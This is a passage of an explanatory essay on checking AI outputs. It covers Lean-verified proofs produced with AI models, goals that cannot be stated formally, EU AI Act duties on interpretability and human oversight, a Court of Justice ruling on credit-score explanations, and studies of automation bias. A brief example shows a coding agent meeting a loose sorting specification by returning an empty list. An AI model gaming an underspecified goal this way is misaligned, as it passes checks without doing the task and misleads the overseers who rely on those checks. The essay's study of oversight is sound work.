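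Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which number in the thousands. If a result has a Lean proof, these failures don't affect whether the theorem is true, because the kernel checks the proof the same way however many attempts were made. For the other results, the failures affect how likely a convincing proof is to be correct. Suppose, with invented figures, that the model correctly solves 300 of 4,000 problems and produces a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the rest. Then 74 of the 374 convincing proofs, or about one in five, would be wrong despite the low error rate.

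Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have released the Lean-verified manuscripts first. That would have spared readers many doubtful proofs, but a Lean check doesn't establish that a result is new or important, or that the author has credited others. Experts told Scientific American that two of the ten results OpenAI published in August used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

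A checked proof can also be nearly unreadable. On 20 November Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, published a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. He produced it with Claude and warned that his own summary of Claude's parts "might make zero sense". James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician, was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists have certified it, but a later article in the newspaper says nobody outside the team had confirmed that the formal statement matches the actual hypothesis. Both reports could be true if the specialists only reran the check.

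Maynard had hoped that a proof would explain why the hypothesis is true. Lean accepts a valid proof whether or not it is clear, so it doesn't encourage solutions that people can follow, whereas training against a weaker checker did so for school maths problems.

### Goals that nobody can state formally

The kernel can check any proof, but someone first has to write the goal as a formal statement. This is practical for much of mathematics and some software, though even there it is easy to leave out a requirement. Suppose a coding agent has to write a program that sorts a list and prove that the output is always in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. The developer also has to specify that the output contains exactly the items in the input, and perhaps that the program finishes within a second and doesn't touch any other files.

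Many tasks people give AI systems have no such statement. Hindustan Times notes that medicine and materials science have nothing comparable to Lean. Nobody can write in logical symbols what makes an apartment suitable for a student or a reply to a customer polite. In the SmartVault, the overseers would need a formal definition of "the diamond is safe" in the terms of the predictor's model, which is the translation they lack.

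A task can also have a precise goal that depends on facts outside the computer. A developer could prove that the greenhouse software commands a 60% opening whenever it receives a reading of 31 °C. The proof would still hold even if the sensor had drifted or the motor was stuck. To prove that the air stays near 24 °C, the developer would have to assume that the sensor is accurate and the motor turns. Lean's kernel can't test whether these assumptions are true, and Lean wouldn't list them as axioms if the developer wrote them as conditions of the theorem.

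## European law: the duty to make outputs interpretable

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires some AI systems to have outputs that people can interpret and controls they can use. The law relies on people to judge what a proof assistant can't check, such as whether a credit decision is fair or a diagnosis is correct.

### Who owes what to whom

Most of the act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes two ways a system can qualify. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under certain EU product laws, or it may be intended for use in one of eight listed areas, such as education or the administration of justice. Most AI agents are not automatically high-risk, so these duties would probably not apply to a coding agent that edits the greenhouse grower's files.

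The act calls the company that puts a system on the market the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*. If a hospital buys a high-risk system that estimates from an X-ray whether a patient has pneumonia, the software company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the overseer might be a doctor.

*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". The provider must also supply instructions stating the system's expected accuracy, the known circumstances that could affect that accuracy and, where appropriate, the system's performance on particular groups of people. If a hospital deploys the system, the provider owes these duties to the hospital and not to its patients.

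*Article 14* requires the provider to design the system, including its "human-machine interface tools", so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to stop the system "in a safe state". The greenhouse's Stop button might not do this on a hot afternoon, because a closed vent would stay closed.

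The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. It requires all these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer should catch.

Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. If a decision based on a system in one of the listed areas significantly harms someone, Article 86 gives that person the right to an explanation from the deployer.

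| Duty | Who owes it | Who should benefit directly |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable output and instructions (Article 13) | Provider | Deployer |
| Tools for monitoring, overriding and stopping (Article 14) | Provider | Deployer's overseers |
| Training, authority and support (Article 26) | Deployer | Overseers |
| Explanation of a decision (Article 86) | Deployer | Person affected |

Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, such as when a camera system matches a passer-by's face to a watch list. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The second person adds little if both look at the same blurred picture. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, though these are some of the uses where a false match could do the most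 harm.

### Later dates and unfinished standards

Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product laws. The amendment was in force by the end of July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

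Even after these dates, many older systems will be exempt. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. In 2035, a bank could therefore still be using a credit-scoring system that first went on sale in November 2027 and isn't subject to Articles 13 and 14. Systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

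The amendment also removed machinery, including many robots, from the direct scope of Articles 13 and 14. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to the EU's machinery law, and these must apply by August 2028.

It is less clear when the right to an explanation takes effect. Article 86, which grants the right, appears to have applied since August 2026, because the postponement covers only part of the act's third chapter and Article 86 is in the ninth. But the article concerns high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk have been postponed. Someone who asked for an explanation before December 2027 might first have to argue that the right already applied.

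The articles don't specify what an adequate display looks like or how to test one. *Harmonised standards* turn such requirements into technical specifications that providers can use to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing them. The European Parliament and Council gave late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

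Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists a standard for quality management as published in 2026, but lists those for transparency and human oversight as still under development. The draft on logging went out for comment in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The human-oversight draft isn't limited to any sector, according to *prSRPS EN 18229-3* (2026), a notice from Serbia's standards institute (ISS), so the same document may have to cover both hospital software and credit scoring.

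To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on some standards if the consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) states that comments from the consultation will then have to wait for the next version. If this happens with the human-oversight standard, an expert who finds a weakness in the draft could be too late to change the first version that providers use.

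### A refused phone contract

A court has already ruled, under an older law, on what counts as a meaningful explanation. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor risk. She asked how the assessment worked. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions.

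On 27 February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to obtain the result. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough.

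The purpose of the explanation is to let people contest the decision, and a formula can be useless for that. Suppose a company calculates a score like this and rejects anyone below 550:

score = 500 + 2 × age + 4 × years at current address − 60 × late payments

A 30-year-old who has lived at her address for two years and has one recorded late payment scores 508. She can't learn from the formula that the company has a late payment on file, or that the minimum is 550. A better explanation would be, "We have one late payment on file for you. Without it, your score would have been 568 and you would have passed." If the late payment belongs to someone with the same name, she now knows what to dispute. A real formula may have hundreds of terms, which makes the problem worse.

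The court's test requires an explanation to be legible and to describe faithfully what the company did. A regulator could check such an explanation by removing the late payment and running the calculation again. But a true explanation can still leave out something important. The same woman would also have passed if she were 51, so a company that mentions only the late payment hides the effect of age.

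The court held that a trade secret objection doesn't automatically defeat a request for an explanation. The company must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see.

Article 86 of the AI Act raises much the same question, although the judgment doesn't interpret that Act. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must also enable people to challenge a decision effectively.

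### Explanations that did not correct the error

The AI Act and the judgment both depend on people using an interpretable output to find mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. The clinicians saw descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

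Some cases came with a model's predictions. The researchers deliberately biased some of these predictions, for example by making the model overestimate pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw an image explanation, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model. Without any AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%.

| Model's predictions | Change without explanation | Change with explanation |
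|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased model, with a 95% interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better. They may have helped somewhat, but even the top of the interval is well short of the 11 points lost. The clinicians also had the symptoms, test results and X-ray, but many apparently gave this independent evidence too little weight.

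The experiment is a few years old and tested only one kind of explanation, highlighting the area of the picture that influenced the model's output. Highlighting does not show that the model uses old age as a sign of pneumonia. A sentence saying so might have worked better.

Training doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Those whose advice contained deliberate errors in three cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no deliberate errors. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped, but the doctors still followed some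 of the bad advice.

### When a person improves the result

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of experiments on people working with AI systems, covering 106 of them. On average, the combination did slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone (Hedges' g of −0.23). The results suggest that oversight helps when people are better than the AI at the task, since the combination then tended to beat both. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the result worse than the AI's alone. Showing explanations made no significant difference on average.

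This is awkward for a law that requires human oversight in all high-risk systems, because people may increasingly oversee systems that are more accurate than they are. But an overseer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still be worth having if they prevent a few very serious errors, or notice that a decision is unfair even though the prediction is correct. The review doesn't measure how often overseers do either.

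Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding aims for a person overseeing a system: taking over when it fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the two together outperform either alone. Article 14 mentions detecting anomalies and overriding outputs but doesn't require the third aim, so the review's comparison sets a stricter standard than the law.

They also recommend more than one layer of oversight. A doctor who sees one 85-year-old patient can't tell that the model overestimates pneumonia in everyone over 80, but someone who compares its predictions with the final diagnoses of several hundred patients could easily find the bias, and could have the model corrected before it misleads more doctors. For systematic bias, this kind of review is probably a better use of people than asking each doctor to be more suspicious.

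### Protection or someone to blame

Some critics argue that mandatory oversight can leave people worse protected. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, describe the overseer as a possible "moral crumple zone", a term from Elish (2019). The person absorbs the blame, as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash, and the faulty system stays in use. Arizona prosecutors did not charge Uber over the Tempe crash, but they did charge the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment.

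Chiodo and colleagues list five sources of failure: the machine, the working process, the interface, the human, and outside pressures such as unreasonable laws. An overseer controls at most one of these. They also criticise Article 14 for taking too simple a view of the human role. A person who can only stop a system has much less influence than one who makes the final choice or one who gives it input repeatedly as it runs.

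When a system repeatedly consults a person, each question reveals something about what the system is doing, which makes the result easier to explain. But it also becomes harder to establish who was responsible for a mistake, because the person and the machine have both shaped the decision many times.

The second criticism, made by Manheim and Homewood (2025) in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, is that the AI Act assumes oversight works without demonstrating it, and leaves standards bodies to define meaningful oversight. They warn that a person whose job is to approve decisions the system has already made adds only a "veneer of human oversight". Approval fatigue makes this more likely when there are many decisions.

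Defenders can answer much of the first criticism by citing the act. Article 14 presents oversight as a way to reduce risks that remain after the provider has met the other requirements, so a doctor's signature doesn't excuse an inaccurate model. Article 26 requires the deployer to give overseers authority and support. A hospital that allowed ten seconds per X-ray would have trouble arguing that it had done so, and the doctor could point to the hospital's failure. Without these duties, employers could still blame their staff, who would have a weaker legal defense.

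Gaube and colleagues share the critics' worry about responsibility without control, but conclude that organisations should design oversight with assigned roles, trained people and suitable tools, and judge it by whether it reduces harm.

The defenders are convincing about what the act requires on paper, but they don't answer the criticism about evidence. A provider could supply a clear display and a working stop button, and a deployer could train its staff, without anyone measuring whether the overseers catch errors. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, proposes reversing the burden of proof, so that a public agency would have to show that its form of oversight works before relying on it. An agency could do this with an experiment like the one with the biased X-ray model, which compared people's decisions with and without deliberate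 errors in the output. CEN and CENELEC could include a similar test in the human-oversight standard while it is still a draft.
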